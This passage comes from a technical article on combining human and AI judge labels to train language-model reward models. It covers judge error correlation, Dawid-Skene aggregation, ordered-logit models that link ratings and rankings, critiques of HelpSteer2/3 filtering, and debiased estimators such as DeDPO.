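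The people can outweigh the judges even if the judges' errors only partly overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured an average error correlation of 0.44 on preference pairs from RewardBench. At that level, three judges count as about 1.6 independent votes, with a total weight of about 1.35. By this rough calculation, the people outweigh the judges at any correlation above 0.08.

Dawid-Skene makes the problem worse, because it has to estimate the accuracies from agreement. If the three judges always give the same label, the solution that best fits the data treats their label as the truth, so they appear to be right 100% of the time. The people agree with them on 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 60% of pairs, so they appear to be right only 60% of the time. This reverses the true order of reliability, and more pairs from the same sources would only reduce the uncertainty around these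 wrong estimates.

Real panels of AI judges gain little from Dawid-Skene. On RewardBench, majority vote and Dawid-Skene each got 92.7% of pairs right when combining the nine judges, while the best single judge got 95.5% right. On one text-classification task, Dawid-Skene lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%, though on another it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy barely helped.

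### Trusted labels

The most direct remedy is to include anchor items, which have labels the team trusts. These might be pairs that experts have discussed, or pairs in which one response contains a checkable error. The team can calculate each source's table from the anchors and keep it fixed while estimating the other labels. If the team adds a few hundred anchors to a large unlabelled set and re-estimates everything, the unlabelled pairs can outweigh the anchors. Debiased estimators also rely on a small trusted set.

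The team has to use the anchors to measure how often the judges are wrong on the same pairs, as well as how accurate each source is. In the example, the team could correctly measure the people's accuracy at 75% and the judges' at 70%, and B would still win by 2.54 to 2.20 because the weights ignore shared errors. With 200 anchors, the margin of error on an accuracy of 75% is about 6 percentage points, so small differences between sources shouldn't affect the weights much. Anchors are also hard to find for questions of taste, where there may be no correct label.

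### Fewer votes for similar judges

Allowing one vote per model family, another way to reduce shared errors, helps less than it seems to because judges from different families also make many of the same errors. In *Nine Judges*, the average error correlation on the classification task was 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different ones. The three pairs with the most correlated errors each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the number of effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items.

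Grouping AI judges by their measured errors is safer than grouping them by brand. Another safer option is to combine all AI judges into a single vote before weighing it against the human votes. Its accuracy on the anchors then determines its weight, as with any other source, so the panel gets more weight than a single judge would if it is more accurate.

A team with more data can model the dependence between judges. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) add a number for each pair of judges to describe how strongly their votes go together. In the most flexible version, this number can vary with the true label. They tested six AI judges on three yes-or-no tasks and estimated all the weights without using correct labels.

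| Task | Equal votes | Reliability weights | Weights that allow for dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage answers a question | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Whether a summary is accurate | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Allowing for dependence between judges helped much more than weighting by reliability alone. But none of these tasks involved choosing between two responses, and the models needed 1,000 to 3,000 items to learn from. The researchers suggest starting with the simple method, testing whether the judges' votes still correlate after allowing for the estimated true labels, and checking any more complex model on a small labelled set.

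### Reliability inside the reward model

A team can also skip the separate voting step and estimate reliability while training the reward model. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a version of the Bradley-Terry model with a reliability parameter $\beta_j$ for each source:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(\beta_j\,[r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)]\big)$$

Suppose the better response scores 1 point higher than the other. A source with $\beta = 2$ chooses it 88% of the time, compared with 73% for a source with $\beta = 1$ and 62% for one with $\beta = 0.5$. A source with $\beta = 0$ guesses at random, and one with a negative $\beta$ tends to choose the worse response.

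This parameter makes errors more common on close pairs, unlike a fixed error rate. If the lead grows to 4 points, the source with $\beta$ at 0.5 chooses correctly 88% of the time. This fits the evidence that contradictions concentrate on pairs of similar quality.

Labels can't determine both the reliabilities and the scale of the rewards. Doubling every $\beta$ and halving every reward gives the same predictions, so the team has to fix the scale, for example by setting $\beta$ to 1 for a trusted group of annotators.

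Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, learned a reliability parameter for each AI judge from comparisons alone. This gave better rankings than averaging the judges' probabilities. Judges with high estimated reliability also tended to have fewer preference cycles, but a consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate. A judge that always chooses the longer response never produces a cycle, because lengths have an order, so it could get a high reliability estimate.

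### Reliability that varies by topic

A single weight is too simple for a source that is good at some topics and poor at others. Suppose an AI judge is right on 90% of grammar questions and 55% of medical ones, while a person is right on 75% of both. If the two topics are equally common, the judge's overall accuracy is 72.5%, which gives it a weight of 0.97 against the person's 1.10. The combined labels therefore follow the person in every disagreement and are 75% accurate. With a separate weight for each topic, the judge gets 2.20 on grammar and 0.20 on medicine, while the person's weight stays at 1.10 on both. The combined labels then follow the judge on grammar and the person on medicine, and their accuracy rises to 82.5%.

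*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) lets reliability depend on known features, such as an annotator's background. The method alternates between adjusting the reward with the reliabilities held fixed and adjusting the reliabilities with the reward held fixed. Part of the reliability formula stays fixed throughout to set the scale. The combined problem can have several solutions, and the proof that the method finds the right one requires a starting point close to it.

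Finer weights also require more trusted labels. If a team divides 200 anchors equally among five topics, each topic gets 40, and the margin of error on an accuracy of 75% grows from about 6 percentage points to 13. Forty anchors are enough to detect the AI judge's weakness in medicine in this example, but not the five-point difference between the people and the judges in the earlier one.

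## Training one reward model on both ratings and rankings

RGPO converted ratings and direct choices into the same three votes before estimating annotators' reliability. That conversion discards how high the ratings were and how far apart they were. A reward model can instead learn from ratings and rankings in their original form if the team assumes that each response has one hidden quality score, which both formats measure with some noise.

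### One score behind both formats

A rating shows roughly where on the scale the score lies. As in AGORA, each source $j$ has its own thresholds between adjacent ratings, the cut points $c_{j,1} < c_{j,2} < \dots$. The chance that source $j$ gives response $y$ the rating $k$ is

$$P(\text{rating} = k) = \sigma\big(c_{j,k} - \alpha_j r(x,y)\big) - \sigma\big(c_{j,k-1} - \alpha_j r(x,y)\big)$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the precision of the source's ratings. The lowest rating has no cut point below it and the highest has none above it. Statisticians call this an ordered logit model. Suppose a person's precision is 1 and their cut points are 0 between a 5 and a 6, and 1 between a 6 and a 7. They will give a response with a score of 0.5 a 7 in 38% of cases, a 6 in 24% and something lower in the other 38%.

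A ranking depends on the difference $d = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$, as in the Bradley-Terry model, with an extra parameter $\tau_j$ for ties:

$$P(A) = \sigma(\beta_j d - \tau_j), \qquad P(B) = \sigma(-\beta_j d - \tau_j), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(A) - P(B)$$

Rao and Kupper proposed this form in 1967. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) explains that $\tau$ is a threshold below which a judge can't tell A and B apart, and that setting it to zero gives the Bradley-Terry model. If $\beta$ is 1, $\tau$ is 0.5 and A leads by 1 point, A wins 62% of the time, B wins 18% and the rest are ties. Davidson's 1970 model treats ties slightly differently, keeping the Bradley-Terry odds between A and B whenever there is a winner. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) builds both versions into DPO, so a team can train on tied pairs instead of dropping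 them.

The joint loss adds up the two kinds of evidence:

$$L_{\text{joint}} = -\sum_{\text{ratings}} \log P(\text{recorded rating}) \;-\; \sum_{\text{rankings}} \log P(\text{recorded outcome})$$

Training adjusts the reward model, the cut points, the precisions and the tie parameters together.

In the onion example, the person rated A 7 and B 6 but then chose B. With the cut points above, both precisions at 1 and no tie option, the scores that make these three labels most probable are nearly equal, at 1.25 for A and 1.50 for B. The AI judge rated both responses 5 and chose B. If its band for a 5 also runs from 0 to 1, the scores that best fit its labels are about −0.05 for A and 1.05 for B. Its ratings and choice hardly conflict, because two responses can get the same rating and still differ in quality. The equal ratings also keep the gap at about 1.1, whereas the choice alone would make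 it grow without limit.

Most of the disagreement that Bansal and colleagues found came from tie conflicts, so the joint loss can use many labels that looked contradictory after conversion. The joint loss can't help if ratings and rankings measure different things. If a confident style sways a judge's rankings but not its ratings, as Tripathi and colleagues found, the shared score will mix quality and style.

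### Why the sources need an overlap set

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, use the same structure to combine thumbs-up ratings with pairwise choices. They cite earlier evidence that a single hidden score can fit both kinds of human judgment well, provided the two formats may differ in precision. Their formula also makes the precision of rankings easier to interpret. If the true scores follow a normal distribution with variance $s$, a ranking of two random items is correct with probability

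$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\beta\sqrt{2s}}{\sqrt{1+2s\beta^2}}$$

With $s = 1$, a $\beta$ of 0.5 means that rankings are right 70% of the time, and a $\beta$ of 1 means 80%. (They use the normal curve in place of the sigmoid, so their values of $\beta$ differ somewhat from those in the formulas above.)

Labels alone can't determine the scale of the scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model with source reliabilities, so the team has to fix one precision at a constant value.

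A more serious problem arises when sources label different responses. Suppose a person has rated only answers from last year's model, averaging 6, and an AI judge has rated only answers from this year's, averaging 5. Either the older answers are better or the person is more lenient. If the reward model raises its scores for all the older answers and the person's cut points rise by the same amount, every rating is as probable as before. The reward model can easily learn to raise those scores because the two models' answers differ in style, and it may then favour the older style for no good reason.

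Rankings between old and new answers to the same prompts would settle the question, as would an overlap set of responses that both sources have rated. If the person averages 6 and the judge 5 on the same responses, they are using the scale differently, and the cut points account for that. The overlap set needs bad responses as well as good ones, since a team can't locate the cut point between a 2 and a 3 from responses that all deserve a 6.

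Rankings alone can't show how responses to different prompts compare, because each ranking covers two responses to the same prompt. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), a dataset for judging the quality of compressed video, has ratings for only some of its videos. It uses a joint likelihood of the ratings and comparisons to extend the quality scores to the rest. These scores correlate highly with scores from the comparisons alone, partly because both use the same comparisons.

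Only ratings show absolute quality, but this information can mislead a team about how well its model chooses between answers. Goldberger and Rudi point out that learning the average quality of all items makes every estimate more certain without helping to choose the best ones, and they admit that their first method wrongly rewarded such learning. Similarly, a reward model can lower its rating loss by learning that hard prompts get low ratings, without getting better at choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

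### How HelpSteer2-Preference collected both formats

The best-known experiment on combining the formats, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), uses a simpler method than the joint loss. It compares ratings and rankings of the same responses. The team, mostly from NVIDIA, already had the HelpSteer2 ratings and released the rankings that the annotators had given alongside them.

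Three to five annotators worked on each task. They first rated both responses on five qualities, including helpfulness, and then chose one as slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, though they could mark both responses as invalid. The choices became numbers from −3 to 3, without a zero, and went through three filters:

1. For each pair, keep the three labels that are most similar to each other. Their average, rounded to a whole number, is the pair's label.
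2. Drop the pair if those three labels span more than two points. This removed 10% of the tasks.
3. Drop the pair if the rounded average is zero. This removed 22% of the remaining pairs and left 7,118.

Weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels, 0.843 after the first two filters and 0.878 after the third. The filters keep labels that agree with each other, so agreement has to rise even if the labels are no more accurate. Only the raw figure of 0.489 describes how well the annotators agreed, but the paper calls the final agreement strong and presents it as a sign of reliable data. Suppose five people label a pair −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2. The three most similar labels are 1, 2 and 2, which look almost unanimous although two of the five people preferred the other response. If five people instead chose between A and B by flipping coins, at least three would always match, so keeping the three most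 similar labels would give perfect agreement on pure guesses.

Filtering may still produce better training data. The team's best model before the final extrapolation step scored 93.7 on RewardBench. It scored 92.7 without the second filter and 92.3 with all the labels instead of the three most similar.

### Why the two formats agreed so closely

The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference between them. Averaging several people's labels and removing outliers both raise this correlation, so it describes the cleaned data better than it describes how consistent any one person is.

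The procedure probably also affected the correlation. Annotators rated the two responses side by side and ranked them immediately afterwards, so they could remember their ratings and choose a ranking to match. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment, students rated and ranked at different times, and the two formats gave the same result on only 60% of pairs. Agreement on pairs is a different measure from correlation, but the result suggests that a high correlation from one sitting is weak evidence of what would happen if annotators rated and ranked in separate sittings.

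The follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), required rankings to be consistent with ratings. Its guidelines match "slightly better" with a helpfulness difference of at most 1 point, "better" with 1 or 2 points and "much better" with at least 2. This rule probably catches careless mistakes, but a team can't then use the data to learn how often the formats naturally conflict. The joint loss would also count two ratings and a ranking as three independent observations, even though the ranking partly repeats the ratings. Annotators therefore need to rate and rank an overlap set in separate sittings if a team wants to use it to measure conflict.

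Among the HelpSteer2 pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5% still had a preferred response. The researchers take this as evidence that rankings separate responses more finely than a 5-point scale. The result fits the cut-point model, but guessing could also produce much of it. If annotators have no real preference and pick one response at random as "slightly better", three labels will all match in a quarter of cases, and the three most similar of five will always match. Annotators were also told to prefer the shorter answer when two were otherwise tied, so some of these preferences may reflect only a difference in length.

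### Whether the rankings added anything in training

Training gives better evidence that the rankings contain extra information. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a reward model on the ratings by regression, and on the rankings with three versions of the pairwise loss. Two of these use the strength of the preference, $m$, which is 1, 2 or 3:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\,\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

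Here $\Delta$ is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The margin loss, which Meta introduced with Llama 2, requires a wider gap for a stronger preference. The scaled loss has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times. The table compares the losses in three cases.

| Score gap in the model | Annotators' preference | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
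|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the chosen response | Slightly better | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 for the chosen response | Much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| 3 for the rejected response | Much better | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss penalises the model heavily in the second case, even though the model ranks the correct response higher. The scaled loss penalises it less in that case and penalises serious mistakes more.

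To combine the formats, the researchers trained on the ratings first and then continued on the rankings.

| Training data | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings only | 93.0 |
| Rankings only, ordinary or margin loss | 91.5 |
| Rankings only, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then rankings with scaled loss | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |
| Ratings, then the same ratings converted to pairs | 92.9 |
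| Rankings, then ratings | 92.2 |

Extrapolation moves the model's weights further in the direction they changed during the ranking stage. The final model led a public leaderboard of more than 140 reward models in October 2024.

A second stage of training on the real rankings added 0.7 points, while a second stage on pairs made from the old ratings added nothing. The rankings also produced better pairs for DPO. The model trained on them won 52.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, compared with 47.7% for the model trained on pairs made from ratings. Both did worse than the starting model, which won 55.7%.

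However, the 0.7-point gain is small, equivalent to roughly 20 of RewardBench's 2,985 tasks. It also appeared only with the scaled loss. The ordinary and margin losses reached 92.7 and 93.0 after the same initial training on ratings. For each setting, Wang and colleagues tested several checkpoints and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score, so they used the benchmark partly to select models as well as to test them. The extrapolation step searched nearly 30 values, which makes its extra 0.4 points even weaker evidence.

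Training in two stages also loses the main advantage of ratings, which is that a single score shows whether a response is good. The model trained only on ratings gives scores between about 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. After the ranking stage, scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and could no longer be read this way. The researchers attribute the poor result of the opposite order, rankings then ratings, to this wide range, because a model that outputs −30 starts the rating stage with a very large regression error. The joint loss should avoid both problems because it uses the ratings throughout training and its cut points adapt to the scores.

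### Learning the cut points for graded rankings

The margin and scaled losses both treat "much better" as three times "slightly better", a ratio nobody has measured. *Beyond Binary Preferences* learns the spacing from the data by applying ordered logit to the score difference. HelpSteer2's seven preference levels have six cut points between them, and the symmetric version places these in pairs at equal distances on either side of zero.

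Suppose the positive cut points are 0.3, 1 and 2. If A leads by 1.5 points, the predicted label is "much better" 38% of the time, "better" 24%, "slightly better" 15%, a tie 9% and a preference for B 14%. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes that with only three levels (win, tie and loss), this is the Rao-Kupper model. The method can therefore supply the ranking half of the joint loss for graded labels.

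The cut points need a penalty on their size. If the model already places every training pair between the right cut points, scaling up all the scores and cut points by the same factor lowers the loss, so without the penalty they would keep growing.

The researchers tested three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The table averages the six results. The soft-label loss assigns a fixed probability to each level of preference strength, such as 0.95 for the strongest.

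| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Learned symmetric cut points | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 |

Learned cut points had the best average on both benchmarks, but they came first in only 7 of the 12 individual comparisons. With Mistral-7B trained on HelpSteer2, for example, the scaled loss led on RewardBench by 80.0 to 77.9. The scaled loss also no longer had a consistent advantage over the margin loss.

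The older losses may have been at a disadvantage because every model trained for eight passes over the data, and Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained with the pairwise losses overfit after one pass. Overfitting might also explain why fitting cut points to the older models after training worked so badly. The best of these models predicted the exact level for 16.1% of test pairs, barely above the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven levels. The model with jointly learned cut points reached 29.7%.

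The paper also reports that score gaps on wrongly ordered pairs were 87% smaller with the new loss than with the ordinary one. That could be partly because the scores were smaller overall, since nothing fixes the scale of a Bradley-Terry model's scores. The number of wrongly ordered pairs is easier to compare, and it fell from 433 to 282.

### Results on newer benchmarks

By 2025 Wang and colleagues, who ran the 2024 experiment, had stopped relying on RewardBench. They called it "no longer relevant" for the best reward models because top scores exceeded 95% and some correct answers could be identified by superficial features. In the mathematics questions, for instance, correct and incorrect answers used different formatting. The team switched to RM-Bench, where a rejected response may differ from the correct one by a single word, and JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can identify the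 correct answer to difficult questions.

HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 pairs from over 6,400 annotators, including specialists in science, programming and 13 languages other than English. The researchers again kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where those differed by more than two points, so the kappa of 0.890 is also inflated. Pairs with an average of zero stay in the dataset and count towards that figure, but were not used to train the reward models. The conventional reward models were trained only on rankings, with the scaled loss and no first stage on ratings.

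The researchers also trained generative reward models, which write an analysis before giving scores. These did learn from both formats. For a pair of responses, the model predicts two helpfulness ratings, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and a ranking $k$ from 1 to 6, and reinforcement learning minimises

$$|h_1 - h_1^*| + |h_2 - h_2^*| + |k - k^*|$$

where the stars mark the annotators' labels. If the annotators gave ratings of 4 and 2 and a ranking of 2, and the model predicts 4, 3 and 3, the penalty is 2.

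| Training | Base model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, then rankings (the 2024 model) | Llama-3.1-70B | 70.7 | 66.9 |
| HelpSteer2 rankings only | Llama-3.3-70B | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| HelpSteer3 rankings only | Llama-3.3-70B | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer3, both formats, generative | Llama-3.3-70B | 72.5 | 53.4 |
| HelpSteer3, both formats, generative | Nemotron-Super-49B | 82.7 | 75.1 |

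The 2024 model, which had led RewardBench, did worse on both tests than a model trained only on the rankings from the same dataset. The rankings-only model also had a newer base model, so the ratings may not have hurt performance, but any benefit from them was smaller than the effect of the other changes.

The generative results are just as hard to attribute to combining ratings and rankings. With Llama-3.3-70B as the base, the generative model trained on both formats scored well below the conventional model trained on rankings alone. It did better only with Nemotron-Super-49B as the base, which had already been trained to reason. The ability to reason before judging therefore seems to matter more here than mixing the two kinds of label.

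A model can also learn to give ratings without seeing any. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) trains a generative model to score one response at a time, using only pairs with a known winner. The model scores each response several times, using written criteria for the prompt. A score for the winner earns a reward if it is above the loser's average, and a score for the loser earns one if it is below the winner's average. Suppose the winner gets 8, 7 and 5 and the loser gets 6 three times. The 8 and the 7 earn a reward because they are above the loser's average of 6, but the 5 doesn't. All three of the loser's scores earn one because they are below the winner's average of 6.7.

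Jian and colleagues compared this method with a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same data.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 78.1 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Bradley-Terry | 86.3 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, PaTaRM | 84.3 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 81.9 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, Bradley-Terry | 89.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, PaTaRM | 87.2 | 80.3 |

The Bradley-Terry models scored highest on RewardBench, but on RM-Bench they scored slightly below the untrained models, while PaTaRM scored well above the untrained models. PaTaRM also writes out its reasoning, which a Bradley-Terry model doesn't, so its gain on RM-Bench may not come from scoring responses one at a time. PaTaRM's training rewards only the order of the scores, so no human label ties a score of 8 to a particular level of quality. A team that needs to know whether a response is good enough, and not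 just better than another, still has to collect some ratings.

None of these papers trains the same base model on ratings alone, on rankings alone and on both, and then tests all three on RM-Bench or JudgeBench. The direct evidence that combining the formats improves a reward model's choices is still the 0.7-point gain on RewardBench from 2024.

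## Experiments and developer reports on combining human and AI labels

The strongest reason to combine human and AI labels is price, since an AI label can cost about a hundredth as much as a human one. Training on all the labels pooled together has worked poorly in the most direct tests. Using human labels to correct or guide the AI labels has worked better, though the evidence comes mainly from image generation, mathematics problems and one large reward-model project.

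### The same budget spent on human or AI data

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared what the same amount of money buys in human labels and in AI labels in *Human or Synthetic?*. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Olmo-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5) to give helpful replies and to summarise Reddit posts. For each task, they fine-tuned each model on the preferred responses and then ran DPO on the pairs.

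They estimated that a human pair cost $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers. An AI pair cost 1.0 cent for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summaries. For the AI pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote the prompts and both responses, and Qwen-3-32B labeled the preferred response.

| Budget | Human pairs | AI helpfulness pairs | AI summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
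| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness data, because Qwen-3-32B judged every pair 32 times in random order. On average, 92% of those votes matched the majority. A team could save most of this money by collecting fewer votes per pair, since repeated votes from one judge don't remove most of its biases.

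Another AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained models' responses with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts. Models trained on AI data made most of their progress in the first few hundred dollars of spending and then levelled off. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000, while the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The researchers suggest this share as an easily measured warning sign of too much training.

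Training on human data from HelpSteer3 hardly improved the models at any budget up to $1,000. At $13,000, it beat the best AI result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summaries, human data stayed below the best AI result for all three models. Small amounts even made performance worse. Qwen won 41% of summary comparisons before training, 20% after training on 230 human pairs, and 53% after training on 12,000, which would cost $15,600. These patterns held at assumed prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per human pair.

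The human sources also differed widely. Training on SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes, left all three models worse than before training. Restricting the data to one pair per post, from question-and-answer forums and with a large difference in votes, didn't solve the problem. The researchers blame the preference signal, but the experiment can't separate bad labels from unsuitable responses, because fine-tuning on Reddit comments teaches a model to write like a Reddit commenter even when the labels are accurate.

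The main comparison has the same problem, since it tests whole datasets and not just labels. Seventy-six examples are too few to teach a base model to hold a conversation, so human data's slow start may have little to do with who chose the better response. A team could teach the basics with cheap AI-written answers and spend its human budget on labels alone. The AI helpfulness data also had an advantage in the test, because its generator was given a sample HH-RLHF conversation as a guide to format and length, and the test prompts came from HH-RLHF too.

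Banerjee and colleagues caution that a stronger generator could raise the limit on what AI data can achieve, and that larger models might respond differently to both human and AI data. They trained only a small set of added weights in each model. The evaluation judge agreed with two of the researchers about as often as the two agreed with each other, but this check covered only 50 comparisons per task.

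### Mixing the two at matched cost

Banerjee and colleagues then allocated 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget to human data and the rest to AI data. AI pairs are so cheap that they still made up most of the helpfulness data.

| Share spent on human data | Human pairs | AI helpfulness pairs | AI summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 63,700 | 33,500 |
| 99% | 9,900 | 12,700 | 6,700 |

The mixtures nearly always did worse than the better source alone, and sometimes worse than either source alone. For Llama on summaries, every mixture had a win rate between 52% and 56%, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best AI-only budget. The researchers conclude that a team should commit to one source.

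The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that pooling two unrelated datasets doesn't combine their strengths. People and AI labelled different responses to different prompts, and every pair counted equally in training. The data therefore couldn't show where the AI judge was wrong. The researchers didn't test smaller shares of human data, and they leave open whether a little targeted human data could improve on AI data alone.

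### Correcting AI labels with a random human sample

A debiased estimator uses human labels to measure the AI judge's errors and subtract their effect. Applied to preference training, it has four steps:

1. Choose a random sample of the pairs and have people label them.
2. Have the AI judge label every pair, including those in the human sample.
3. Calculate the average training loss on the AI labels for all pairs.
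4. On the human sample, add the average loss under the human labels and subtract the average loss under the AI labels.

The result is

$$L_{\text{debiased}} = \underset{\text{all pairs}}{\text{average}}\; L(\text{AI label}) \;+\; \underset{\text{human sample}}{\text{average}}\big[L(\text{human label}) - L(\text{AI label})\big]$$

The same arithmetic works for a simple percentage. Suppose an AI judge chooses the longer response in 75% of 10,000 pairs. In a random sample of 1,000 of those pairs, the judge chooses it 76% of the time and people choose it 52% of the time. The difference is −24 points, so the corrected estimate for all pairs is 75 − 24 = 51%. This is one point lower than the estimate from human labels alone because, based on the judge's labels, the sample had a slightly higher share of pairs with an attractive longer response than the full set.

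If $r$ is the share of pairs that people labelled, the loss can also be written as

$$L_{\text{debiased}} = H + (1-r)\,\big(A_{\text{rest}} - A_{\text{sample}}\big)$$

where $H$ is the average loss on the human labels, and $A_{\text{rest}}$ and $A_{\text{sample}}$ are the average losses on the AI labels outside and inside the human sample. With a random sample, the two AI terms are equal on average and cancel. A biased judge therefore can't change which preferences the loss favours on average. The AI labels serve only to reduce the noise that comes from having few human labels.

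How much the AI labels help depends on how often the judge agrees with people. If a choice of A is coded as 0 and a choice of B as 1, and people are evenly split, a human label has a variance of 0.25. If the judge's errors favour neither side, the difference between the human and AI labels has a variance equal to their rate of disagreement. At 75% agreement that is also 0.25, so the correction doesn't make the estimate more precise. Multiplying both AI terms by a factor below 1 improves precision and keeps the estimate unbiased. The best factor here is $2a-1$, where $a$ is the agreement rate. The table shows how many human labels alone would be as informative as 1,000 human labels combined with AI labels for a much larger set.

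| Agreement with people | Full correction | Best factor |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 714 | 1,099 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 1,333 |
| 85% | 1,667 | 1,961 |
| 95% | 5,000 | 5,263 |

The best judge in the study by Cao and colleagues reached 60% to 76% agreement. At that level, the AI labels would add at most about 37% to the value of the human sample under these assumptions. A judge that shares more of the annotators' preferences would add much more.

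The correction works only if people label a random sample, or at least one in which every pair had a known, nonzero chance of selection, and the judge has not learned from those same labels. A judge that has learned from them will match them unusually well, so the correction will be close to zero even though the judge is still wrong on other pairs.

### DeDPO, a test on image models

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, tested this loss, called DeDPO, on text-to-image models. They took 5,000 image pairs from each of two datasets, kept the human labels for 1,250 and had Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can read images, label the other 3,750. The table shows PickScore, an automatic measure trained on human choices between images, for two versions of the image model Stable Diffusion.

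| Dataset and model | 1,250 human labels | Simple mixture | DeDPO | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic, SD1.5 | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| Pick-a-Pic, SDXL | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| HPDv2, SD1.5 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.71 | 21.61 |
| HPDv2, SDXL | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

On Pick-a-Pic, DeDPO did about as well as training on four times as many human labels. Its gains over a simple mixture of human and AI labels were much smaller on HPDv2, within the variation between runs. The AI labels matched human ones 93% of the time on HPDv2 and 83% on Pick-a-Pic, so HPDv2 had less bias to remove. It also had less room for improvement, since SD1.5 scored the same with 1,250 human labels as with 5,000.

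About 20 people then compared images without knowing which model had made them. Excluding ties, they preferred DeDPO to the simple mixture 54.1% of the time overall and 57.3% of the time for visual quality. They preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels to DeDPO 54.0% of the time, so DeDPO came close to full human labelling but probably didn't equal it.

The choice of training pairs may have increased the measured gain. Pham and colleagues used PickScore both to select clearer pairs and to evaluate the models. With randomly chosen Pick-a-Pic pairs, DeDPO's lead over the simple mixture on SD1.5 fell from 0.20 to 0.06. DeDPO still had a clear lead on a different automatic measure, ranking first among the compared methods on 28.7% of prompts, against 23.1% for the mixture.

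When the model being trained supplied its own labels, the correction raised PickScore only from 21.79 to 21.84. This fits the requirement that the judge be independent of the human labels.

The loss can also be used on text, because it needs only a pairwise loss and both sets of labels. A team could use it with ordinary DPO or to train a reward model. The gain may differ on text, since AI judges often agree with people less on chat than Qwen2.5-VL did on these images. The correction also moves the model towards whatever the annotators prefer, so it would preserve a human preference for flattery.

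Another risk is overfitting. DeDPO is equivalent to giving each human-labelled pair the target

$$\text{AI label} + \frac{1}{r}\,(\text{human label} - \text{AI label})$$

When people label a quarter of the pairs, a pair on which the AI chose A (0) and the person chose B (1) gets a target of 4. As with an overcorrected robust loss, training on this pair keeps increasing the score gap, and only similar pairs limit the increase. Pham and colleagues used equal numbers of human-labelled and other pairs in each batch, which lowered the multiplier from 4 to 2. This also reduced the weight on the AI terms from 0.75 to 0.5, much as the scaling factor above does.

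### Deciding where to spend human effort

Random sampling spends much of the human budget on pairs the AI judge already gets right. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, study how to divide a budget more efficiently when there are two kinds of human judgment. The expensive kind gives the correct answer, while the cheaper kind says only which of two AI guesses is closer to it. If the cheap judgment costs 1 unit and the full one costs $\rho$, the budget $B$ requires

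$$\rho\, n_{\text{full}} + n_{\text{cheap}} \le B$$

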